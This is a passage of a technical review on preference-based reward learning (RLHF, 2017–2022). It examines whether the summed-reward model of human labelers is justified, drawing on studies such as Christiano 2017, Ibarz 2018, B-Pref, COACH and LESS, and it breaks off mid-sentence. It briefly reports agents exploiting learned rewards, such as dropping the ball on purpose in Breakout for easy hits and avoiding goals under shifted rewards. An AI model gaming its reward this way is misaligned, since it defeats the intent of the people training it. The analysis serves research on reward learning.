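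This was a sensible correction, and it shows that the authors considered whether the official reward matched what people could judge. But the correction concerned which reward labelers had in mind and did not test whether they added that reward up. A torque penalty enters both the partial return and the regret, so removing it brings human answers closer to both models.

### Episodes of fixed length

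Christiano and colleagues also removed every variable-length episode, and this change had larger consequences. In the standard robot tasks an episode ends when the robot falls over, and in Atari it ends when the agent runs out of lives. The researchers found that an agent can learn about the task from such endings even when it can't see the reward. An agent that receives a positive predicted reward at each step will learn to stay on its feet because falling ends the rewards, even if no labeler has expressed a view on falling. The team wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, so they let the robot episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the true reward. In Atari they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended, so that play became one continuous episode.

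Other researchers have taken the same precaution for the same reason. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and imitating demonstrations, warns that evaluations in environments with termination conditions can be very misleading, because people design those conditions by hand for each environment and so give away significant information about the reward.

The reason is a good one, but the change also made the robot tasks easier to fit with a summed score. When a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. A clip that stops at the fall doesn't include this loss, so its partial return looks fine. When a penalty replaces the ending, the clip's summed reward can include part of that loss.

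Fixed lengths also conceal a failure of the summed-reward formula that occurs even if labelers follow it perfectly. Take any reward function $r$ and add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. For a clip of $k$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} (r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + kc$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the sums for two $k$-step clips by $kc$ each, so the difference between them doesn't change. The predicted probability of every choice therefore stays the same, and so does the loss. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine $c$, however many there are.

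Suppose an agent in the grid task starts six steps from the goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. If $c$ is 2, each step earns +1 instead.

| | True reward, −1 per step | Shifted reward, +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal (6 steps) | −6 | 6 |
| Wander and arrive after 20 steps | −20 | 20 |
| Best policy | Take the shortest route | Never reach the goal |

An agent trained on the shifted reward avoids the goal, because it stops receiving reward once it gets there. The labelers' choices fit both columns equally well.

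If every episode lasts 100 steps, the problem disappears. Suppose the agent stays at the goal once it arrives and earns 0 per step there under the true reward, which the shift turns into 2. Walking straight to the goal then earns −6 under the true reward and 194 under the shifted one. Wandering and arriving after 20 steps earns −20 under the true reward and 180 under the shifted one. The direct route is ahead by 14 under both rewards, so the agent learns the right behaviour with either.

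Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, so they shifted the learned rewards to average zero. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but in a task that can end early, it is a guess that can change what the agent learns to do. Every step in the grid has the same true reward, so the shift would make every reward 0 and leave the agent with no reason to go to the goal.

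Under the regret model, people's choices can be used to distinguish the two rewards. If each step earned +1 until the goal, walking toward the goal would be a mistake with positive regret, so the model would predict that people prefer to see the agent walk away. People's choices would contradict that prediction.

Knox and colleagues observed this failure with human choices about a small delivery game that ends when the vehicle reaches its destination or hits a sheep. On their scale, an optimal policy scores 1 and a random one scores 0. When both clips in every pair had the same number of steps before the end of the game, the reward learned with the summed-reward model produced a policy that scored −12.7. The regret model's policy scored 0.999 on the same data. The summed-reward model no longer failed this way once the researchers added pairs in which the game ended earlier in one clip than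 in the other. A clip with one step of play gains $c$ from the shift and a clip with three steps gains $3c$, so the constant no longer cancels. This fix also assumes that labelers assign no value to the time after the game ends.

Knox and colleagues suggest that the custom of giving tasks a fixed length "may be partially attributable" to this weakness, since researchers would have seen poor results without it. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has justified the custom on those grounds. The suggestion is plausible for the field as a whole, because people tend to keep whatever setup works. For the 2017 paper, the only documented motive is to avoid leaking task information, which is enough to explain the choice.

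Whatever the motive, researchers who followed the custom did not see agents avoiding their goals. Such a failure would not have proved that labelers judge clips by something other than the sum of rewards, because it also happens when labelers do add up rewards. But it would have given researchers a practical reason to examine the formula closely, and the 2017 tasks did not give them one.

### The case for steering labelers

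This report has so far treated the instructions as a confounder that stops the 2017 results from being evidence about how people choose. An engineer could object that if the aim is a usable reward function, instructions that make people answer the way the algorithm expects are part of a well-designed system, just as a thermometer comes with directions on where to put it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose changing how people express their preferences without changing the reward they have in mind, and some of these interventions worked in their experiments. They argue that any model of choice will miss some individual differences, so it makes sense to bring people's choices closer to the model as well. They add that even a model that perfectly described how people choose might be the wrong one to use if another allowed simpler algorithms or needed fewer comparisons. They also consider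 partial return easier for people to compute than regret, which matters when a contractor spends only a few seconds on each pair.

The 2017 instructions look reasonable in this light. The contractors didn't know the robots and could not have guessed that right was better than left. Telling them to disregard the agent's situation was also a natural response to clips that begin in different states. The paper doesn't explain the rules, and nothing in it suggests that they were written to protect the equation.

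The engineering argument still needs evidence that the steering works, which the 2017 experiments did not collect. It also doesn't settle which model to steer people toward. Labelers who follow the sum perfectly can't convey the constant, so in a task that ends at a goal, an agent trained on their labels could learn to stay away from the goal. Knox and colleagues also favour nudging people, but toward regret or another model under which people's choices reveal more about the task. For robots that run for a fixed time, the sum was good enough and easier to apply.

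If we accept the engineering argument, the 2017 results also show less than they seemed to. If the formula worked because the contractors' instructions suited it, then those instructions are as much a part of the method as the formula. A researcher who uses the formula for different tasks, with labelers given different instructions or none, can't rely on the 2017 agents as evidence that it describes those labelers.

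## 2018 to 2021: simulated labelers and the shortage of human choices with a known reward

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers made the 2017 method much more efficient. In most of their experiments a program answered the queries, though people answered some of them. Whether those human answers could have tested the summed-reward assumption depends on which tasks they concerned and what the researchers did with them.

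### Who answered the queries

The direct successor to the 2017 experiment, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then trained on a reward network fitted with the 2017 formula, including its 10% allowance for random answers. A program that knew the game's reward gave most of the labels. In one set-up the researchers also used contractors, who gave 6,800 labels per game on the full schedule and 3,400 on a reduced one. If every game had one human run on each schedule, the total was about 92,000 human choices, roughly twice as many as in the 2017 benchmark experiments. The researchers measured success by the game score after 50 million steps.

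Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to learn more from each label. The agent explores on its own before it receives any feedback, so the first clips are varied enough to be worth comparing. It also recalculates the reward for all its past experience whenever the reward network changes. On nine simulated robot tasks, a script answered every query according to the true reward. It gave as few as 400 labels on the walking and running tasks and as many as 50,000 on the hardest manipulation tasks. The researchers reported the true return or the success rate over ten runs.

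The human trainers in PEBBLE were its authors. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. Walker, a two-legged robot, had earned the maximum benchmark score while walking on one leg, and they taught it to use both with another 200. The demonstrations used 500 human choices in total, and the evidence that the training worked consists of still frames and videos.

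Bıyık, Losey and colleagues ran two robotics user studies for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). In the first, 15 participants each gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries about a robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They then rated the trained robot in a survey. The second study compared two ways of choosing queries. Fifteen participants answered queries about a simulated driving task and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 answered queries about the real arm, with 30 queries each. If participants answered 30 queries in each environment, the two studies collected about 1,500 choices.

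Participants in the second study also rated which of two final trajectories better matched their preferences. These ratings measure how well a method learned someone's preferences more directly than policy return does. But both trajectories came from reward functions learned with the same kind of score, so the ratings compare two ways of asking questions and don't test the score. Only the simulated users had a known reward, and for them the researchers measured how closely the learned feature weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones.

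### Six simulated labelers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced *B-Pref*, a common benchmark for these methods, with two walking tasks, two manipulation tasks and simulated labelers instead of human ones. Agents are scored on the walking tasks by their average return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and on the manipulation tasks by their success rate. Lee and colleagues considered perfect labelers unrealistic, so they built several human failings into the simulated ones.

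The perfect labeler, Oracle, always picks the clip with the larger sum of true reward. The general formula from which the researchers derive the others is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\Big]\Big)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r$ is the true reward. The number $\beta$ controls how reliably the labeler picks the clip with the higher score. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the labeler stops making errors. The number $\gamma$ controls how much the earlier steps count, and at $\gamma = 1$ all steps count equally.

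Each of the other five labelers changes one thing about Oracle:

- **Random error.** Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary logistic rule, under which close calls produce most of the errors.
- **Mistakes.** The labeler finds the clip with the larger sum, and the program then reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$. The reversal is as likely for an obvious pair as for a close one.
- **Skipped queries.** The labeler discards the pair if even the better clip falls short of a threshold, that is, if $\max(\sum_A r, \sum_B r) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
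- **Ties.** If $|\sum_A r - \sum_B r| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$, the labeler calls the clips equal.
- **Short-sightedness.** With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last step of a clip has full weight, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In a 50-step clip the last seven steps carry just over half of the total weight.

The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the average reward that the current agent collects over the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

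The name "short-sighted" is slightly misleading. This labeler gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning, but none to what would happen after the clip ends. It would therefore rate the two grid clips from the first section equally, because both earn −1 per step, even though the agent approaches the goal in one and retreats from it in the other.

| Labeler | Score it uses | Answer on the two grid clips |
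|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Sum | Arbitrary, since the sums are equal |
| Random error | Sum | 50% each |
| Mistakes | Sum | Arbitrary |
| Skipped queries | Sum | Discards the pair or picks arbitrarily, depending on the threshold |
| Ties | Sum | Calls a tie |
| Short-sightedness | Sum with more weight on later steps | Arbitrary, since both weighted sums are −1.9 |

None of the six variants would favour the clip in which the agent approaches the goal. Each scores a clip by a weighted sum of its rewards, with equal weights in five of the six. They differ mainly in the choice rule and in the answers the labeler can give.

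Using the benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that agents learned fairly well from Oracle and from the labelers that skipped queries or called ties, but often did badly when some labels were wrong. On the four-legged robot, agents did even better with skips and ties than with Oracle's perfect answers.

The learning algorithm always assumes a score that weights every step equally, and only the short-sighted labeler uses a different one. This labeler is therefore a small test of what happens when the assumed score is wrong. The researchers plot its results but do not discuss them. The mismatch is also mild for walking robots, because one part of a steady walk looks much like another, so the weighted and unweighted sums will mostly favour the same clip.

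Lee and colleagues acknowledged that each of their simulated labelers might not match real human behaviour, and suggested combining several flaws in one labeler. But a labeler with any combination of these flaws would still score clips by a weighted sum of rewards.

### Why simulated labels could not test the assumption

An experiment with simulated labelers cannot test whether people choose by adding up rewards, because a program that adds up rewards makes the choices in their place. If the agent learns its task, the algorithm can learn from a labeler of that kind. If the agent fails, the cause may be too few labels, too much noise or an unstable training algorithm.

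Measuring held-out fit instead of policy return would not help. Let $P$ be the model that generates the labels and $Q$ the model that a researcher uses to predict them. On average, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\text{expected loss}(Q) = H(P) + \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term, the entropy of $P$, measures how unpredictable the labels are and doesn't depend on $Q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. So the model that generated the labels always has the lowest expected loss. If a simulated labeler chooses by applying the logistic rule to summed rewards, the summed-reward formula would beat regret even if no human had ever chosen that way. A simulated labeler that minimised regret would produce the opposite result, and neither result would show how people choose.

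A reader could easily mistake results from simulated labelers for facts about human judgement. In PEBBLE, for example, Lee and colleagues found that comparing longer clips worked better than comparing single steps, and suggested that longer clips provide more context. But a script answered these queries by adding up the true reward, which requires no context, although a person would need context to judge a clip. The experiment therefore shows how much a reward network can learn from sums of different lengths, but not how long a clip people can judge well.

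Simulated labels can still reveal that a method fails under ideal conditions. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents playing the submarine game Seaquest never learned to surface, even with a labeler that answered perfectly. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and an agent that stayed down gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost to the penalty. Human labels would have made it harder to trace the failure to this training set-up.

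### The case for simulation

The practical case for simulated labelers is strong. Ibarz and colleagues tested three set-ups that used comparisons on nine games, each with four label budgets and three runs per budget, for a total of just over a million labels. People would have needed about 1,400 hours to provide them at 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues used to estimate human effort. The wages would have been about $10,000 at the rate in Christiano and colleagues' cost estimate, which a large laboratory could afford. Scheduling would have been a bigger obstacle, because contractors labeled new clips about every six hours while the agent trained, and at that pace one run lasts around ten days.

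A simulated labeler also makes comparisons between algorithms fair, because it applies the same standard to every agent and is unaffected by fatigue. Recorded human labels are a poor substitute because each algorithm produces an agent with its own clips, and labels for one agent's clips are of little use for training another. A laboratory without contractors can also repeat a simulated experiment exactly.

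In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave another reason for simulating labelers. They wrote that a standard benchmark with real people is difficult because "we do not have ground truth access to the human's reward function". This is the closest these papers come to documenting the shortage of suitable data, but Lee and colleagues were writing about evaluating algorithms and did not discuss testing the summed-reward formula.

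The arguments about cost and fairness don't apply to such a test, which needs only one fixed set of clip pairs with human answers. Researchers can then check how well every model of choice predicts those answers, without training an agent or comparing algorithms. At 750 labels an hour, collecting 5,000 answers takes less than seven hours.

### A near-test in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues came closer to testing the assumption than anyone else in these years. They had human choices about clips with a known game reward, and they investigated why human labels gave different results than simulated ones. Their contractors had no reinforcement learning experience and followed the 2017 rule of judging only the outcome visible in the clip. Agents trained with human labels did about as well as agents trained with simulated labels on most games and better on BeamRider, but clearly worse on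 Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The researchers listed four possible causes of poor performance. The reward network might not fit the labels, or the agent might not maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the labelers might also make mistakes or have a different reward in mind from the game's. The list doesn't include labelers who have the game's reward in mind but score clips by something other than its sum. Any such labelers' answers would have looked like mistakes or like a different reward.

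Ibarz and colleagues reported that their human labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of cases, but did not explain how they counted mistakes. If a mistake meant choosing the clip with less game reward, then the sum of game reward correctly predicted 90% to 95% of human choices, which would be the best evidence for the summed-reward assumption from the whole period. They may instead have counted answers that seemed plainly wrong, in which case the figure would measure carelessness. Their list of causes slightly favours this second reading, because it separates mistakes from differences in reward, and a count based on game reward would have mixed the two.

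Even if summed reward had predicted 95% of the choices, that would not have shown it was the right score, because regret might have predicted as many or more. The choices that could distinguish the two models are probably among the few that the researchers counted as mistakes.

They also tested how much mistakes matter by giving a simulated labeler various error rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference on most games but substantially hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge. These mistakes were random, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But a labeler who judges by a score other than summed reward will depart from the sum in the same kinds of situations every time, so more labels reinforce the pattern.

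For each game, the researchers plotted the reward network's training loss next to the lowest loss the labels allowed, which is above zero because every tie adds at least 0.69. On Enduro the loss was more than four times this minimum, although the simulated labeler had followed the summed reward exactly. The car earns points continuously according to its speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point. The labeler always preferred the higher-scoring clip, but the network never learned to tell such clips apart. The agent still learned to play well. If human labels had produced the same loss, someone might have taken it as evidence against the summed-reward formula.

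To see what the reward network had learned, Ibarz and colleagues divided a trained agent's play into stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and stretches of 1,000 steps. They plotted each stretch's total learned reward against its total game reward. If the two matched perfectly, the points would lie on a straight line.

The reward learned from human labels matched the game's reward well on Enduro. On Qbert and Hero, it matched well over 1,000 steps but only roughly over 25. The human labels did not capture small differences on Qbert, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. On Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward did not match the game's.

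The good match on Enduro is some evidence that the contractors' choices followed the game's reward. It is weaker evidence about whether they judged clips by summed reward or by regret, because Enduro, like the running tasks of 2017, rewards steady progress, and on such tasks the two measures mostly favour the same clips.

The researchers explained the three mismatches by saying that labelers had a different reward in mind from the game's score. On Montezuma's Revenge the labelers penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. On Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. That explanation is reasonable, but some of these choices also fit labelers who wanted only a high score and judged clips by regret. A death on Montezuma's Revenge does not lower the score when it happens, but it reduces the points the agent can still score.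 The same is true of a missed ball in Breakout, which uses up a life.

The agents sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart gave them an easy hit, which also counts against the idea that labelers judged by regret. Under regret, a dropped ball would have carried a penalty and a good hit would only have avoided one, so an agent trained on such labels should have gained nothing by dropping the ball. This behaviour suggests that labelers valued hits for their own sake, or that the network learned the value of a hit better than the penalty for a miss.

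When Ibarz and colleagues examined the labels, they also found that the human labeler preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. Instead of exploring further, the agents got stuck in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The researchers concluded, in line with earlier work, that people are bad at designing intermediate rewards. But the labeler may have been judging clips by what seemed likely to come next, rather than designing rewards. If so, the summed-reward formula forced the network to treat that judgement as reward collected during the clip, which an agent can collect repeatedly by going back and forth.

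The experiment doesn't settle which reading is correct, because nobody established which reward the contractors had in mind. But by 2018 researchers had noticed that human choices differed systematically from those the sum of game reward would predict, and had attributed the differences to the reward rather than to the model of choice.

### Which datasets existed

| | Human choices collected | Ground-truth reward known | Held-out fit reported | Rival score model tried | Choices released |
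|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | About 44,000 on benchmark tasks, plus those for new behaviours | Yes, on benchmark tasks | No | No | Unclear |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Up to about 92,000 | Yes | No | No | No release mentioned |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020 | About 1,500 | Only for simulated users | No, surveys instead | No, but two choice rules | Unclear |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | 500 in the main demonstrations | Not for the behaviours that people taught | No | No | No release mentioned |
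| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, 2021 | None | Yes | No | Only a simulated short-sighted labeler | None to release |

"Known" in the third column means known to the experimenters. The last column is the least certain, because researchers sometimes release data without mentioning it in the paper. The 2018 team, like the 2017 team, used its held-out comparisons only to adjust the regularisation.

The two choice rules in Bıyık and colleagues' study differ in whether the labeler has an "About Equal" button. With the button, the labeler needs a noticeable difference between two scores before choosing firmly. At the study's setting, a labeler comparing two clips with identical scores answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. Both rules use the same score, a weighted combination of trajectory features like the one in the group's earlier work.

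The participants who made these robotics choices watched each trajectory to the end of the task. If both trajectories in a pair also began in the same state, the choices could not have distinguished summed reward from regret in any case.

The table also shows that researchers mostly used people for tasks without a reward function, such as backflips and personal driving styles, and programs for tasks that had one. This makes sense, since learning from people is most valuable when nobody can write the reward down, and a program is cheaper when somebody can. But a direct test needs human answers on a task with a known reward, which this approach rarely produces. The Atari and robot benchmarks of 2017 and 2018 were the exceptions.

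### What was lacking

Human choices were not scarce. Knox and colleagues observed in 2023 that many recent studies used real human preferences while assuming that summed reward had generated them. Together, the 2017 and 2018 teams had well over 100,000 human choices on tasks whose reward the simulator could compute. Something else must have been missing, and there are four possible explanations.

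Outside researchers needed the human answers and the clips those answers referred to, or they had to recruit their own labelers. If neither team published its data, that would explain why other groups did not run the test, but not why the two teams that owned the data did not.

The simplest check would have been to take pairs of clips with equal game reward, where the agent lost a life in only one, and count how often people preferred the other. If people only add up game reward, they should choose each clip about equally often. This check needed no new data and hardly any computing. Even if just 1% of the 2018 choices came from such pairs, that would be about 900 answers, enough to measure the preference rate to within about three percentage points. Ibarz and colleagues noticed in their labels that people penalised deaths, but they did not report such a count or try another score.

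Nobody could compute regret exactly for these games and robots, but estimates of state value were available. The training algorithms in PEBBLE and B-Pref already estimate future reward, and both papers include agents trained on the true reward for comparison. These estimates describe how well a particular agent would do, which may be far from the best possible, and their errors would make regret look like a worse model of preferences than it is. A test using them would therefore have been fairly convincing if regret had won, but hard to interpret if the sum had won.

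The most serious gap was the lack of a shared reward. The contractors knew roughly what good play looked like, but nobody had taught them the game's reward or checked that they were using it. The count of lost lives could have shown that people do not simply add up game reward, but they might still have been adding up a reward of their own that included a penalty for dying. Similarly, a gait with the maximum benchmark score for PEBBLE's Walker robot looked wrong to the people watching it, so they evidently had a different reward in mind.

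The missing-data explanation is therefore correct in a narrow sense, because none of the five papers describes human choices made under a reward that the labelers had learned. But a team that already had contractors, a labeling interface and a simulator could easily have filled the gap. It could have picked a simple game, explained the scoring, tested the contractors on it and collected a few thousand answers in a day or two. Knox and colleagues worked with such choices in 2022, using a small delivery game. The shortage of data can explain why nobody ran the test on labels collected for another purpose, but not why the teams best placed to collect the right labels didn't do so. Their papers suggest that they were instead trying to train better agents with less human effort.

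## 2017 to early 2022: studies of human judgement that left the sum alone

While some teams worked on training agents with fewer labels, other researchers studied how people judge behaviour. Several found that the standard models of human feedback were wrong, and two groups showed this in experiments with human participants. But they studied other kinds of feedback or other parts of the model, and left unchanged the assumption that a labeler scores a clip by summing its rewards.

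### Praise that depends on what came before

In January 2017, five months before the comparison method appeared, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment on praise and punishment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the ratings on a scale from −50 to 50.

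The researchers had programmed the dog's walks in advance, so it did not learn anything. Each participant saw three walks. In the first two, depending on the participant's group, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route. The third walk was the same for everyone, with the dog taking the detour. Participants also heard beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The researchers then compared how the groups rated the first step of the third walk.

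| Condition | First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating | Advantage over earlier behaviour | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 | Positive | Negative |
| Steady | The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero | Negative |
| Degrading | The shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

The improving group, which had seen the dog do worse, tended to praise the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. The improving group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. If people rated a step by its reward, all three groups should have given it the same rating.

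MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 1 for an agent that always picks the worst action, 0 for an agent that always picks the middle one, and −1 for one that always picks the best.

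The advantage explains why people praised the same step in one group and punished it in another, but it predicts neutral ratings in the steady group and the harshest ratings in the degrading group, whereas the steady group had the lowest mean. Perhaps those participants were losing patience with a dog that repeated its detour after two rounds of feedback. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour than that it follows this formula. The optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret, can't explain the praise, because it compares each action with the best one and so is negative for the detour in all three groups.

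The researchers built their proposal into an algorithm called COACH, which adjusts the agent's policy by using each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, an older method that learns a reward function from the feedback, the robot learned only three of them. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the training strategies that COACH was designed for. The robot's success, like policy return, is therefore weak evidence of how people generally give feedback.

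### What happened to the finding

Christiano and colleagues cited this work in their 2017 paper. They fairly objected that the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would be impractical for Atari games, where learning takes thousands of hours of play. Their discussion of earlier work does not mention the experiment's result about how people judge.

On paper, it would have been easy to carry the result over to comparisons. Suppose a labeler scores a clip by adding up the advantages of its actions. In a deterministic task without discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

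$$\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \text{partial return} + V^\pi(\text{end}) - V^\pi(\text{start})$$

This is the formula for regret with the sign reversed and the agent's usual behaviour substituted for the best possible behaviour. If the agent usually heads for the goal, the grid clip from the first section that approaches the goal would score 0 and the other would score −4, so the labeler would favour the first. Researchers could have built a rival to the summed-reward model from the dog experiment in 2017.

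The dog experiment gave researchers a reason to test comparisons, but its result might not have held for them. The dog's trainers followed one learner from walk to walk and had heard how good it was. A contractor in 2017 saw pairs of very short clips from an agent whose policy kept changing, and may have had little idea of what the agent usually did. The second clip also gives the labeler something to judge the first against, which a trainer rating a single step doesn't have.

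Later work kept the finding within its original setting, in which people give feedback as positive and negative signals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used the same kind of feedback and extended COACH to agents that learn from screen images in Minecraft.

The two lines of work met in 2020, when Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, described many kinds of feedback with one formula. They treated each kind as a choice from a set of options, where every option $c$ stands for a robot trajectory $\psi(c)$:

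$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

This is the Boltzmann model, in which $\beta$ measures the person's reliability, as it does in B-Pref. With only two options, the model becomes the logistic rule. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories being compared. When a person switches a robot off, the options are the trajectory in which the robot stops and the one in which it carries on.

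Jeon and co-authors relied on the dog experiment to model praise and punishment. Since people judge a robot relative to their expectations, they treated praise as choosing what the robot did and punishment as choosing what the person had expected it to do. They did not make a similar change for comparisons, where they still scored each trajectory by its own reward.

In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant in which people choose between actions instead of trajectories and judge each action by $Q^*$, the reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves optimally. For two actions from the same state, a difference in $Q^*$ is exactly a difference in regret, so this variant is the regret model for clips that last one step and start in the same state. Jeon and colleagues present it as something one can consider, and their table of feedback types still scores comparisons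 by the trajectory's reward.

They also justified the exponential form of the rule. Suppose a person doesn't always find the best option and settles for an average reward that falls short of the best by some amount $\epsilon$. Of the many probability distributions with this average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. This argument supports the noise model, but it assumes that people are trying to choose the option with the most reward. It would work equally well with negative regret as the score.

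The experiments comparing types of feedback used simulated people. In small grid worlds, demonstrations gave more information early on, and comparisons became more useful later.

### A human test of the choice rule

A different group of robotics researchers did test the choice rule on people. The Boltzmann model has a known weakness with duplicate options. Suppose two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right path reduces the probability of the left path to 25%, although the person still faces roughly the same decision between left and right.

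Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories are available:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R$ is its reward and $s$ measures how similar two trajectories are. Three near-identical paths together get about the weight of one path.

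They tested the two models online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. The researchers recognised that they could tell participants to take a short path around an obstacle but could not be sure that participants cared about nothing else. So they used a control group to measure the appeal of the two sides. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people chose the left one. Another group saw the same left path with three similar paths on the right. From the control group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that the left share falls to

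$$\frac{0.475}{0.475 + 3 \times 0.525} \approx 0.23$$

The new model, LESS, predicts that the share choosing the left path stays at 47.5%. Of the 37 people in this group, 41% chose it, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The sample was small enough that the result is compatible with any true share between roughly 25% and 57%, so the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS.

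This experiment came closer to a direct test of a preference model than anything the 2017 and 2018 teams reported. It used human choices and a case where two rival models made different predictions, and its control group meant that the researchers didn't need to know people's exact reward. But it tested only the choice rule. All the paths ran from the same start to the same goal, so summed reward and regret would rank them identically.

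The result also has no consequence for comparisons of two clips. With only two options, A and B, the LESS formula gives

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\exp(R(A))}{\exp(R(B))} \times \frac{s(B,B)+s(B,A)}{s(A,A)+s(A,B)}$$

Similarity works the same in both directions, and every trajectory is equally similar to itself, so the second fraction equals 1 and only the ordinary logistic rule remains. A researcher could accept everything in the study and keep using the 2017 formula unchanged.

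The study weakens the explanation that cost or difficulty prevented a test. Asking a few dozen people online to choose between paths on a grid is neither expensive nor technically difficult, and a robotics group had done it by early 2020. The same kind of experiment could have tested summed reward against regret, though it would have needed more choices per model and participants who understood the reward. Bobu and colleagues wrote that studies in more realistic settings would be useful but that the lack of a known reward would complicate them.

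### Criticism of the whole human model

By 2022 some researchers were criticising the Boltzmann model more broadly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (April 2022) introduced a model of people who make systematic errors, and it predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. The paper concluded that if a model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from their behaviour. This is also the reason to test the summed-reward formula under a known reward. But the study concerned the actions people take themselves, such as when they work alongside an AI system, and it left reward learning to future work.

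The broadest criticism appeared in June 2022, the same month as the first direct test of summed reward. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argued that models of human feedback are too simple because they treat people as rational apart from some unbiased noise. They wanted models that account for differences between people, the social setting, and changes over time as people get tired or learn more about the system. They welcomed the B-Pref benchmark, which simulates flawed labelers, as progress, but noted that those flaws were not based on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

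Their paper is a call for research and contains no human data of its own. It lists 18 open questions, such as how personality affects feedback and when a system can rely on a user's answers. None of them is about whether people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. The criticism concerns the whole idea of a rational labeler, so it could apply to the score as well as the noise, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

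Lindner and El-Assady write that researchers used simple models of humans mainly because such models "make learning more tractable". This is about as close as the literature of the period comes to documenting a motive. It is a judgement by critics about human models in general, so it can't establish why any particular team kept the sum. But it fits the sum well, because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step.

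*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Lindner and El-Assady among the critics of the Boltzmann model, but still describes the model as widely used and says that the score it uses is usually the return of a trajectory.

### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

Researchers dissatisfied with policy return could instead compare the learned reward function directly with the true one. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues developed a measure for this, the EPIC distance, which does not depend on how well an agent trains. But it was designed to ignore the kind of difference that a wrong model of the labeler can produce, so it could miss errors caused by the summed-reward assumption.

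Different rewards can recommend the same behaviour, and potential shaping is one way to produce such a pair. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

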